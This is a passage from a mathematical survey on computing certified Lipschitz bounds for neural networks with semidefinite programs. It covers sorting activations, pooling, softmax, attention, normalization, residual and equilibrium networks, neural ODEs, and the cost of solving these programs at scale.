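For MaxMin, $I - vv^\top$ is half of $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, so the two versions agree. For larger groups, the Householder activation preserves $m - 1$ directions, while GroupSort preserves only one. The single weight $\gamma$ applies equally to all $m - 1$ directions, although separate weights would also be valid.

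### The chain for feed-forward networks

The program becomes much simpler if $S$ and $P$ are zero. The constraint then has no terms that mix $\Delta z$ and $\Delta v$, so the large matrix inequality breaks up into one small inequality per weight matrix:

$$W_i^\top T_i W_i \preceq T_{i-1}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, l, \qquad \text{with } T_0 = \rho I \text{ and } T_l = I .$$

This chain has a direct interpretation. Each $T_i$ defines a weighted squared length, $\Delta^\top T_i \Delta$, for changes in layer $i$. The inequality for $W_i$ ensures that multiplying by the weight matrix does not increase the weighted length, and the GroupSort constraint ensures the same for the activation. Following a change from the input to the output gives

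$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert_2^2 \le \rho \, \lVert x - y \rVert_2^2 .$$

The two-neuron network $g$ from earlier has $W_1 = (1, 1)^\top$ and $W_2 = (1, -1)$. If MaxMin replaces ReLU, the pre-activations $x$ and $x - 1$ are already in the right order, and the output is always $x - (x - 1) = 1$. The Lipschitz constant is 0, while the weight-norm product is still 2. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\gamma = -1$,

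$$T_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = W_2^\top W_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_1^\top T_1 W_1 = 0 ,$$

so the chain certifies $\rho = 0$. The input changes only the sum of the pair, and the output depends only on the difference. Without $\gamma$, the matrix $T_1$ would have to weight both equally, and the bound would be 2.

Pauli and colleagues also list variants that have fewer unknowns and need less computation. One sets $\gamma = 0$ and keeps a single $\lambda$ per group, and another uses one $\lambda$ and one $\gamma$ per layer. With a single $\lambda$ per layer and no $\gamma$, the chain reduces to $\lambda_i \lVert W_i \rVert_2^2 \le \lambda_{i-1}$, which gives exactly the weight-norm product. For ReLU networks, LipSDP-Layer also has one unknown per layer but can still improve on the product, as it does for $g$.

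#### When dropping S and P loses accuracy

Pauli and colleagues set $S = P = 0$ in their experiments with feed-forward networks. In their tests this did not change the bounds, and their appendix states without proof that it never does. A small network shows that it can. Take one input, two MaxMin pairs and one output, with

$$W_1 = (1, 1, 1, 1)^\top, \qquad W_2 = (1, 1, -1, -1) .$$

The output is the sum of the first pair minus the sum of the second. MaxMin preserves both sums, and both grow at the same rate in $x$, so the output is constant and the Lipschitz constant is 0. With $S = P = 0$, the best value is $\rho = 16$, which gives $L = 4$, the same as the product of the weight norms. With $T = 0$ and $S = P = \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ for each pair, the matrix inequality holds with $\rho = 0$.

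The chain misses this because $T$ has a separate block for each pair, so no constraint connects the two sums. When $\tau = \nu$, the terms with $S$ and $P$ combine to

$$-2\nu \, (\mathbf{1}^\top \Delta z - \mathbf{1}^\top \Delta v)^2 .$$

This term is zero for actual inputs, and for changes that violate the sum rule it is a penalty that the program can make arbitrarily large. The single-ReLU form of MaxMin satisfies the sum rule by construction, so ordinary LipSDP applied to that form has the same optimal bound as LipSDP-NSR with $S$ and $P$.

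We can also keep the chain. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the changes in the sums of two groups, sorting preserves the product $s_i s_j$ as well, so the matrix $T$ can contain blocks $\gamma_{ij} \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ between groups. In the example, $T_1 = W_2^\top W_2$ has this form and gives $\rho = 0$. Such couplings between neurons made LipSDP-Network invalid for slope-restricted activations, but they are valid here because they rest on an exact equation that holds for every pair of inputs. However, the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of groups.

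Setting $S$ and $P$ to zero always keeps the bound valid, since removing multipliers cannot lower it, and makes the program much faster to solve. Tests by Pauli and colleagues suggest that the loosening may be negligible for trained feed-forward networks, but they found that dropping both matrices does loosen the bound for residual networks.

### What the constraints use and what they ignore

For a single MaxMin pair, the two properties capture nearly everything. If the sum of the pair is fixed and its length cannot grow, the output change must be

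$$\Delta v = \begin{pmatrix} d & 1 - d \\ 1 - d & d \end{pmatrix} \Delta z \quad \text{for some } d \text{ between 0 and 1} .$$

These are exactly the changes that MaxMin can produce for a given $\Delta z$. In the example with $\Delta z = (3, -1)$ and $\Delta v = (1, 1)$, $d$ is 1/2. As with ReLU, the constraint does not depend on the biases or on where the inputs lie. For example, two inputs that both have $z_1 > z_2$ always give $d = 1$, but the constraint still allows every other value of $d$.

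The constraints of Pauli and colleagues lose additional information for groups of three or more. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* relies on GroupSort also being nonexpansive in the maximum norm, meaning that no output coordinate changes by more than the largest change in any input coordinate. The constraints do not include this property. For $\Delta z = (1, -1, 0)$, they allow $\Delta v = (2, -1, -1)/\sqrt{3}$, which has the same sum and length. Its first entry is about 1.15, but sorting cannot change any output by more than 1 when no input changes by more than 1. For pairs, the maximum-norm property follows from the sum and length properties.

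The ReLU constraint gives each neuron its own weight and includes the lower slope limit of 0, so LipSDP uses the fact that a neuron never reverses the direction of a change. The sorting constraints have no lower limit for single neurons. In the chain, any improvement they give over the weight-norm product must come from weighting some directions more than others, either one group against another or the sum of a group against the differences within it.

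Because the constraint enters the program only through the middle matrix, Pauli and colleagues could reuse it in other settings. For networks with one output, they bound the change in the output relative to the largest change in any input coordinate. This program adds the condition $(\Delta x_j)^2 \le 1$ for each input coordinate and gives each condition a nonnegative weight. They also adapt the programs to convolutional networks and equilibrium networks. For equilibrium networks, a similar matrix inequality first establishes that the hidden-layer equation has exactly one solution.

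For small networks, Splittgerber's ExLipBaB algorithm computes the Lipschitz constant exactly instead of using the relaxation. ReLU, GroupSort and max-pooling networks are piecewise linear, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm on any piece. ExLipBaB repeatedly splits the input region into smaller polyhedra and computes an upper bound on the Jacobian norm for each. It discards a polyhedron once its upper bound falls below a norm already found elsewhere. The running time is exponential in the worst case, but stopping early still gives valid lower and upper bounds. Earlier exact methods, such as LipMIP and LipBaB, handle only ReLU.

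### Pooling, softmax, attention and normalization

Modern networks contain other parts that are not slope-restricted scalar functions. The table gives their Lipschitz constants over all inputs in the Euclidean norm. The layer normalization entry omits the learned scale that usually follows, and $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero.

| Component | Lipschitz constant | Usable in LipSDP |
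|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, separate windows of $k$ entries | $1/\sqrt{k}$ | Yes, as a linear map |
| Max pooling, separate windows | 1 | Yes |
| Max pooling, 3×3 windows moved by one pixel | 3 | Yes |
| Softmax | 1/2 | Yes, with equal weights |
| Dot-product self-attention | None | Only for limited inputs |
| Batch normalization after training | Depends on stored values | Yes, as a linear map |
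| Layer normalization | $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | Yes, with equal weights |

#### Pooling

Pooling layers shrink an image by replacing each window of pixels with its average or maximum. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* includes both kinds in a layer-by-layer program. If $\mu$ is the Lipschitz constant of the pooling layer, the program requires $\mu^2 X_k \preceq X_{k-1}$, where $X_{k-1}$ and $X_k$ are the matrices used to weight changes in the layer's input and output, respectively. For max pooling, both matrices must be diagonal, because the maximum may come from a different pixel in each channel of the image.

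Max pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1 when its windows do not overlap. *LipSSD* (2026) presents an object detector with a certified Lipschitz bound. The detector has a max-pooling layer with overlapping 3×3 windows and a stride of one pixel, so each pixel belongs to up to nine windows. If a pixel is the maximum in all nine, a change in it appears nine times in the output, and the Euclidean norm of the change grows by a factor of $\sqrt{9} = 3$. The detector uses GroupSort in place of ReLU. Its other pooling layers return the square root of the sum of squares in each window, which preserves gradient norms if the windows do not overlap.

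The constraint for max pooling is valid but fairly weak. If all four pixels in a 2×2 window change by 1, the maximum changes by 1. But the input change has Euclidean length 2, so the constraint allows the output to change by as much as 2. A tighter description uses $\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. Three ReLUs are enough for a 2×2 window, and their slope constraints rule out the change of 2, but they make the semidefinite program larger.

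This weakness may matter in practice. For a small convolutional network with max pooling, trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the layer-by-layer program gave a bound of 3,182.6. Cutting the network at its pooling layers and multiplying the bounds of the pieces gave a tighter bound of 3,134.8, although cutting normally loosens a bound. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* attributes this partly to the max-pooling constraint and partly to its compact description of convolutions, which also loosens the bound somewhat.

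#### Softmax

As described earlier, softmax satisfies the slope constraint with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ if all neurons have the same weight, but $\beta$ can be lowered to 1/2. The Jacobian of softmax at output probabilities $p$ is $J = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. For a vector $u$ of input changes, $u^\top J u$ is the variance of the entries of $u$ under $p$. If these entries range from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$, their variance is at most $(u_{\max} - u_{\min})^2/4$, and $(u_{\max} - u_{\min})^2 \le 2\lVert u \rVert_2^2$. The norm of $J$ is therefore at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 when two classes have probability 1/2 each.

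Softmax outputs always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0. One could add this equation to the program in the same way as the sum rule for GroupSort.

#### Attention

Brau and colleagues state that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each token, a vector representing a piece of the input, with a weighted average over all tokens. The weights come from a softmax of inner products between tokens.

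Two tokens that are single numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are enough to see the problem. If all weight matrices equal 1, the new value of the first token is

$$\frac{e^{x_1 x_1} x_1 + e^{x_1 x_2} x_2}{e^{x_1 x_1} + e^{x_1 x_2}} .$$

At $x_1 = 0$, the derivative of this expression with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2^2/4 + 1/2$. It is 25.5 for $x_2 = 10$ and 2,500.5 for $x_2 = 100$, and it grows without limit. The growth comes from the inner products, not from softmax. Inner products multiply the inputs by each other, so a large second token amplifies small changes in the first. No finite $L$ therefore holds for all inputs, whatever the choice of multipliers. If the inputs stay within a bounded region, the derivative is bounded and a finite $L$ exists.

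#### Normalization

Batch normalization shifts and rescales each channel. After training, it uses stored means and variances that no longer depend on the input, so it is a linear map plus a constant, and we can merge it with the neighboring weight matrix.

Layer normalization computes the mean and variance from the current input. It first subtracts the mean, which is a linear step, and then maps the result $y$, a vector with $n$ entries, to

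$$\frac{y}{\sqrt{\lVert y \rVert_2^2 / n + \epsilon}} .$$

This is the gradient of the convex function $n\sqrt{\lVert y \rVert_2^2/n + \epsilon}$, whose curvature lies between 0 and $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The convex formulation therefore applies, and layer normalization satisfies the quadratic constraint with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, again with equal weights. For $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, $\beta$ is about 316 at each layer. The curvature is close to this limit only for inputs whose entries are all nearly equal, but a global bound has to cover those inputs. Without $\epsilon$, there would be no finite constant.

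Layer normalization also bounds the input to an attention layer placed directly after it, because its output has Euclidean norm at most $\sqrt{n}$. The two layers together therefore have a finite Lipschitz constant, although the factor of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ can make the product of their separate bounds very large.

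## Networks with skip connections

A residual network adds the input of each layer to its output. One residual block computes

$$h(x) = x + G \, \varphi(Wx + b) ,$$

where the weight matrices $W$ and $G$ stand before and after the activation function. The direct path from $x$ to the output is the skip connection, and the rest is the branch. Luo and colleagues credit this design with keeping gradients stable, which makes much deeper networks trainable. The LipSDP inequality for feed-forward networks does not cover it, because there the input reaches the output only through the activations.

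### The triangle-inequality bound

The simplest bound treats the two paths separately. The skip connection passes on the input change $\Delta x$ as it is. If the activation never increases distances, the branch adds a change of length at most $\lVert G \rVert_2 \lVert W \rVert_2 \lVert \Delta x \rVert_2$. By the triangle inequality,

$$L \le 1 + \lVert G \rVert_2 \lVert W \rVert_2 .$$

If the branch has several layers, any Lipschitz bound for the branch can replace $\lVert G \rVert_2 \lVert W \rVert_2$. For a chain of blocks, the product of the blocks' bounds is a Lipschitz bound for the whole chain.

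The bound is the same for $x + G(x)$ and $x - G(x)$, although the two blocks can behave differently. The block $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has slope 2 for positive inputs, so its bound of 2 is exact. The block $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $\min(x, 0)$ and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its bound is also 2. Composing fifty copies of this second block still gives $\min(x, 0)$, while the product of their bounds is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

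*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* points out that this bound does not use the fact that the activation never decreases. The bound must therefore also hold for activations such as the absolute value, for which $x - |x|$ has slope 2 when $x$ is negative.

### The matrix inequality for one block

When the activations change by $\Delta v$, the output of the block changes by $\Delta x + G \Delta v$. The squared length of this vector contains the cross term $2 \, \Delta x^\top G \Delta v$, which depends on the sign of $G$. Adding the neuron constraints for slopes between 0 and 1 gives the condition

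$$\begin{pmatrix} (1 - \rho) I & W^\top T + G \\ T W + G^\top & -2T + G^\top G \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, extended LipSDP to residual blocks in this way. For slopes between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and a skip connection with its own matrix $H$, the inequality becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} H^\top H - \rho I - 2\alpha\beta \, W^\top T W & (\alpha + \beta) W^\top T + H^\top G \\ (\alpha + \beta) T W + G^\top H & -2T + G^\top G \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

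The proof is the same as for a feed-forward network.

For $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, we have $W = 1$ and $G = -1$, and the multiplier is a single number $t$. The matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 - \rho & t - 1 \\ t - 1 & 1 - 2t \end{pmatrix} .$$

When $t = 1$, the off-diagonal entries are zero and $\rho = 1$ satisfies the inequality, so the program certifies the true constant, $L = 1$. Araujo and colleagues use the same cancellation to build residual layers with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound of 1.

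For $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the off-diagonal entries are $t + 1$, which no permitted $t$ can cancel. The inequality then requires

$$\rho \ge 1 + \frac{(t+1)^2}{2t - 1} ,$$

and the right side is smallest at $t = 2$, where it equals 4. The program gives $L = 2$, which is again exact.

With slope limits of 0 and 1, the bound for a block with a plain skip connection can never be less than 1. The certificate has to cover every slope matrix $D$, including $D = 0$, which removes the branch and leaves only $x$. For example,

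$$x - \tfrac{1}{2} \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2} \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = \tfrac{x}{2}$$

has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. One of the two neurons is always on, but the constraints allow both to be off.

### A closed formula that depends on the sign

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* also derives a bound that requires no solver. It uses the loop transformation described earlier, which splits the activation into $\varphi(z) = \tfrac{1}{2} z + \psi(z)$. The remainder $\psi$ has slopes between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. Moving the linear part into the skip connection and then applying the triangle inequality gives

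$$L \le \lVert I + \tfrac{1}{2} G W \rVert_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert G \rVert_2 \lVert W \rVert_2 .$$

This bound never exceeds the simple bound, because its first term is at most $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert G \rVert_2 \lVert W \rVert_2$. It is exact for both scalar blocks, giving $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$ with the minus sign and $\tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$ with the plus sign.

The program can still do better when a block has several neurons. Take the block

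$$x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 2) ,$$

whose steepest slope is 2. The simple bound is 3.5 and the loop-transformation bound is 2.25. LipSDP gives the exact value of 2, with $T = \mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac{1}{2})$, because it can weight the two neurons differently.

### Branches with several layers

The branches of common residual networks contain more than one layer of activations. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, derived the inequality for this case. For the block $x + G \varphi(W_2 \varphi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2)$ with slopes between 0 and 1, it is

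$$\begin{pmatrix} (1-\rho) I & W_1^\top T_1 & G \\ T_1 W_1 & -2T_1 & W_2^\top T_2 \\ G^\top & T_2 W_2 & -2T_2 + G^\top G \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

The corner blocks contain $G$ because the output adds the input directly to the last activations. Without the skip connection, these blocks would be zero. Juston and colleagues call this pattern cyclic because the nonzero blocks link the layers in a ring.

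No multiplier appears in the corner, so nothing can cancel $G$ there. If $\rho = 1$, the top left block is zero. A negative semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros throughout that row, so $G$ would have to be zero. The inequality therefore cannot hold with $\rho = 1$ for any branch of this kind that contributes to the output.

This can loosen the bound even when the extra layer does nothing. The block $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ is the same function as $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and its pattern bound is also 1, because the Jacobian is $1 - d_1 d_2$. With $T_1 = 2/3$, $T_2 = 2$ and $\rho = 4/3$, the matrix is

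$$-\frac{1}{3} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

which is negative semidefinite and certifies $L = \sqrt{4/3} \approx 1.155$. Other multipliers cannot improve on this. Adding the values of the quadratic form at $(9, 3, -1)$ and $(0, 3\sqrt{2}, 2\sqrt{2})$ gives $108 - 81\rho$ whatever the multipliers are, so $\rho$ must be at least 4/3.

Juston and colleagues use their inequality to construct networks with a chosen Lipschitz bound rather than to analyze existing ones. They reverse the sign of the matrix and eliminate one block row at a time to factor it as $LDL^\top$, where $L$ is triangular (not the Lipschitz bound) and $D$ is block diagonal. They choose the weights so that every block of $D$ is positive definite. With slopes between 0 and 1, the first block is $\rho I - H^\top H$, so a network with $\rho = 1$ needs a skip matrix $H$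 of norm below 1. They report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over the layers of Araujo and colleagues on 121 datasets, most of them small and tabular. An earlier paper, *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network* (2025), also builds residual networks from an inequality whose matrix is tridiagonal except for extra off-diagonal blocks.

### Many blocks

A residual network with $l$ blocks computes

$$x^i = x^{i-1} + G_i v^i, \qquad v^i = \varphi(W_i x^{i-1} + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, l ,$$

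and its output is $x^l$. Pauli and colleagues unroll this recursion. Substituting each block into the next gives

$$x^i = x^0 + G_1 v^1 + \dots + G_i v^i ,$$

so the input of every block is the original input plus the contributions of all earlier branches. The pre-activations of block $i$ therefore change by

$$\Delta z^i = W_i \Delta x^0 + W_i G_1 \Delta v^1 + \dots + W_i G_{i-1} \Delta v^{i-1} .$$

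As for feed-forward networks, we stack the input and all activations into one vector $(x^0, v^1, \dots, v^l)$. The matrix that turns it into the pre-activations is now lower triangular, and a second matrix again picks out the activations:

$$\tilde A = \begin{pmatrix} W_1 & 0 & \cdots & 0 & 0 \\ W_2 & W_2 G_1 & \cdots & 0 & 0 \\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots & \vdots \\ W_l & W_l G_1 & \cdots & W_l G_{l-1} & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \end{pmatrix} .$$

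The output changes by $\Delta x^0 + G_1 \Delta v^1 + \dots + G_l \Delta v^l$, which is the row of matrices $\tilde C = (I \;\; G_1 \; \cdots \; G_l)$ times the change in the stacked vector. The squared length of this change involves the matrix $\tilde C^\top \tilde C$, which contains $G_i^\top G_j$ for every pair of residual blocks $i$ and $j$. For slopes between 0 and 1, the complete inequality is

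$$\begin{pmatrix} \tilde A \\ \tilde B \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & T \\ T & -2T \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \tilde A \\ \tilde B \end{pmatrix} + \tilde C^\top \tilde C - \mathrm{diag}(\rho I, \, 0, \, \dots, \, 0) \preceq 0 .$$

Pauli and colleagues state it for GroupSort and Householder activations, with their own middle matrix. (The last row of their printed inequality contains $G_1^\top G_1$ where $G_l^\top G_1$ belongs, but their proof has the correct entry.)

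Multiplying out the products shows why the result is dense. For $i < j$, the block that links the activations of blocks $i$ and $j$ is

$$G_i^\top (W_j^\top T_j + G_j) ,$$

which is generally not zero, however far apart the two blocks are. The skip connections carry the contribution of block $i$ unchanged to every later block and to the output. By contrast, the block-tridiagonal matrix that Syed and Hu use for feed-forward networks has only 51 nonzero blocks above the diagonal when there are 50 hidden layers. The matrix for a residual network with 50 blocks has 1,275.

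#### Splitting the dense matrix

The dense inequality does not break up by layer on its own, but the unknown transition matrices from *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* make this possible, and the method also covers residual layers. With a matrix $X_i$ that weights changes in the output of block $i$, the inequality for one block is

$$\begin{pmatrix} X_i - X_{i-1} & W_i^\top T_i + X_i G_i \\ T_i W_i + G_i^\top X_i & -2T_i + G_i^\top X_i G_i \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 , \qquad X_0 = \rho I, \quad X_l = I .$$

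Each inequality ensures that the weighted squared length does not increase from $x^{i-1}$ to $x^i$. Adding them gives the dense inequality. Conversely, every solution of the dense inequality provides suitable matrices $X_i$. The largest total that the terms of the later blocks can reach, starting from a change $\Delta$ in $x^i$, is a quadratic function of $\Delta$, and $X_i$ is its matrix. The two forms therefore have the same optimal bound. However, the matrices $X_i$ add unknowns. In a network of width 64, each $X_i$ between two blocks adds 2,080.

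### Analyzing all blocks at once

It takes less computation to solve the small inequality for each block and multiply the bounds. This corresponds to restricting every $X_i$ in the joint program to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the joint program never gives a larger bound than the product.

The joint program gives a tighter bound than the product of the blocks' Lipschitz constants when different blocks stretch different directions. Suppose a network has two inputs and two blocks, where the first block adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ to the first coordinate and the second adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ to the second coordinate. Each block has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4. The network's Lipschitz constant is only 2, because each coordinate is stretched by just one block. The joint program gives this value with multipliers of 2 for both neurons and $X_1 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$,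 which puts more weight on the coordinate that the second block will stretch. With ten such blocks, each stretching a different coordinate, the product is 1,024 and the joint bound is still 2.

The loop transformation also has a version for many blocks, called LipLT. With $\hat H_i = I + \tfrac{1}{2} G_i W_i$, it computes a bound $m_i$ on the change in the pre-activations of each block,

$$m_i = \lVert W_i \hat H_{i-1} \cdots \hat H_1 \rVert_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j < i} \lVert W_i \hat H_{i-1} \cdots \hat H_{j+1} G_j \rVert_2 \, m_j ,$$

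and obtains the bound for the output from the same formula with $i = l + 1$ and $W_{l+1} = I$. For the two blocks above it gives 2.5, which is better than the product of 4 but worse than the joint program's 2. LipLT keeps the products of successive matrices together and so takes some account of direction, but it adds up the contributions of the branches as if they all pointed the same way. The number of matrix norms grows with the square of the number of blocks. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* computes many of them in parallel on a graphics processor, which makes the running time grow only linearly with depth.

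If the blocks have a single input and output, each $X_i$ is just a number, and the joint program cannot improve on the product. This happens in the network

$$y = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad f(x) = y - \tfrac{1}{2} \mathrm{ReLU}(y) .$$

A positive $x$ gives $y = 2x$, which the second block halves again. A negative $x$ passes through both blocks unchanged. The network is therefore the identity function, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its Jacobian in terms of the two slopes is

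$$(1 + d_1)\left(1 - \tfrac{d_2}{2}\right) ,$$

which equals 2 for $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 0$. No bound that allows the two slopes to vary independently can be smaller than 2. The triangle inequality gives $2 \cdot 1.5 = 3$. Multiplying the two LipSDP bounds gives $2 \cdot 1 = 2$, and so does the joint program, for which the multipliers 2 and 1/2 turn the matrix into

$$\begin{pmatrix} -3 & 3 & 0 \\ 3 & -3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -3/4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{with } \rho = 4 .$$

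The slopes $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 0$ never occur together here, because $y$ is positive whenever $x$ is. Whether they can occur together depends on the biases, which the program does not use. If the second block were $y - \tfrac{1}{2} \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 2)$, inputs between 0 and 1 would activate the first neuron but not the second, and the network's slope there would be 2. Both networks have the same weight matrices, so a method that ignores biases must return a bound of at least 2 for both.

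The error compounds with depth. Ten copies of the original pair, applied in sequence, still compute the identity function, but the bound is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

### Sorting activations need more constraints

For GroupSort and Householder activations, the constraint of Pauli and colleagues replaces the one for slopes. The inequality for a single residual block is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} (1-\rho) I + W^\top (T - 2S) W & W^\top (P + S) + G \\ (P + S) W + G^\top & -T - 2P + G^\top G \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

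In their tests on feed-forward networks, setting $S = P = 0$ did not change the bound. With a skip connection, $G$ appears off the diagonal, and only $P$ and $S$ can offset it. Consider the block

$$h(x) = x - \tfrac{1}{2} \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \, \mathrm{MaxMin}(x)$$

with two inputs. MaxMin preserves the sum of the pair, so the block subtracts the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ from each of them. This is a projection, and its Lipschitz constant is 1.

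With $S = P = 0$, the best bound is 2, which the triangle inequality also gives. The matrix $T$ only enforces that the squares of the two sums are equal, $(\mathbf{1}^\top \Delta v)^2 = (\mathbf{1}^\top \Delta z)^2$. This would also hold if MaxMin reversed the sign of the change in the sum, in which case the block would double that change instead of removing it. In a feed-forward network with a single pair, this reversal would not affect the length of the output change.

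The matrix $P$ adds the equation $(\mathbf{1}^\top \Delta v)(\mathbf{1}^\top \Delta z - \mathbf{1}^\top \Delta v) = 0$, which rules out the reversal. With $T = S = 0$ and $P = \tfrac{1}{2} \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, the off-diagonal blocks are zero, the bottom right block is $-\tfrac{1}{2} \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, and the inequality holds with $\rho = 1$.

Pauli and colleagues found in experiments that one can drop either $S$ or $P$ without changing the bound for a residual network, but not both. Some algebra explains this. Let $s$ and $r$ be the changes in a group's sum before and after sorting. The three equations behind $T$, $P$ and $S$ are

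$$s^2 - r^2 = 0, \qquad r(s - r) = 0, \qquad s(r - s) = 0 .$$

Subtracting the third equation from the second gives the first. Since the weights of all three can have either sign, using any two of the equations is equivalent to using all three. Without $S$ and $P$, only the first equation remains.

### Equilibrium models and neural ODEs

Deep equilibrium models take the idea of feeding the input to later layers to its limit. Their hidden layer $z$ is the solution of

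$$z = \varphi(Wz + Ux + b_z), \qquad \text{with output } y = W_o z + b_y .$$

One can think of this as a network with infinitely many identical layers, each of which receives the original input again. If the input changes by $\Delta x$, the pre-activations change by $W \Delta z + U \Delta x$ and the activations by $\Delta z$. For slopes between 0 and 1, the Lipschitz condition is therefore

$$\begin{pmatrix} TW + W^\top T - 2T + W_o^\top W_o & TU \\ U^\top T & -\rho I \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

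Revay and colleagues derived a condition of this type, and Pauli and colleagues adapted it to sorting activations.

The sign of the weights again matters. Repeated use of the triangle inequality gives the bound $\lVert W_o \rVert_2 \lVert U \rVert_2 / (1 - \lVert W \rVert_2)$, but only if $\lVert W \rVert_2 < 1$. The equation $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - z)$ has $W = -1$, so this bound does not apply. Its solution is $z = x/2$ for positive $x$ and $z = 0$ otherwise, so the exact Lipschitz constant is 1/2. With $T = 1/2$, the matrix inequality holds for $\rho = 1/4$, which certifies this constant.

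The inequality compares the solutions for two inputs, so each input must have exactly one solution. For sorting activations, Pauli and colleagues guarantee this with a second matrix inequality. They consider the differential equation $\dot z = -z + \varphi(Wz + Ux + b_z)$, whose equilibria are exactly the solutions of the original equation. If the second inequality holds, any two trajectories approach each other exponentially fast in a weighted norm, so there is one equilibrium and all trajectories converge to it.

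A neural ODE, where ODE stands for ordinary differential equation, replaces the sequence of blocks with continuous time:

$$\dot z(t) = G \varphi(W_0 z(t) + W_1 t + b_0) + b_1 , \qquad z(0) = x ,$$

and the output is $z(1)$. Approximating the equation with $n$ short time steps gives a residual network with $n$ blocks, each of which adds $1/n$ times the right-hand side. For two trajectories that differ by $\Delta z$, the squared distance changes at the rate $2 \, \Delta z^\top G \Delta v$. The inequality

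$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & G + W_0^\top T \\ G^\top + T W_0 & -2T \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0$$

limits this rate to $\rho \lVert \Delta z \rVert_2^2$. Integrating from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ gives the Lipschitz bound $e^{\rho/2}$. Pauli and colleagues prove the version for sorting activations, and the argument is the same for slope-restricted ones. The term $G^\top G$ from the residual block is absent because it shrinks with the square of the time step.

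The counterparts of the two scalar blocks are $\dot z = -\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\dot z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. For the first, setting $T = 1$ allows $\rho = 0$, which gives a bound of 1. This is exact, because negative values do not change and positive ones shrink. For the second, the smallest possible $\rho$ is 2, which gives a bound of $e \approx 2.718$. This is also exact, because positive values grow by that factor. A bound based only on $\lVert G \rVert_2 \lVert W_0 \rVert_2$ would be $e$ in both cases.

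## Solving the program for large networks

The LipSDP matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, and LipSDP-Neuron also has one unknown weight per neuron. The program is manageable for small digit classifiers, but the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet alone give a matrix with more than 140,000 rows. Since 2019, researchers have found several ways to shrink the program or solve it with less computation, only some of which loosen the bound.

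### Why general-purpose solvers fail

MOSEK, the solver used in the 2019 experiments, uses an interior-point method, which moves toward the optimum through the inside of the permitted region and solves a system of linear equations for all the unknowns at each step. It needs few steps, but each one takes a lot of computation. In the 2019 experiments, the solution time for single-layer networks grew almost with the cube of the number of neurons. At that rate, a single hidden layer of 30,000 neurons would take about five days.

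Memory usually runs out first. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues ran MOSEK on a server with 528 GB of memory, and it failed on a small convolutional network for MNIST whose matrix has 4,021 rows. The matrix takes only about 130 MB, so intermediate results used nearly all of the memory. The limit depends on the software, since Fazlyab and colleagues had solved a program with 3,000 hidden neurons on a computer with 16 GB. But for the AlexNet layers, just storing the full matrix would take 158 GB.

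Convolutional layers make the problem worse. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, but LipSDP needs the layer "unrolled" into an ordinary weight matrix with a separate copy of those weights for each position. A layer with 32 channels on a 14 × 14 image has only a few thousand different weights but 6,272 neurons.

### Splitting the matrix without loss

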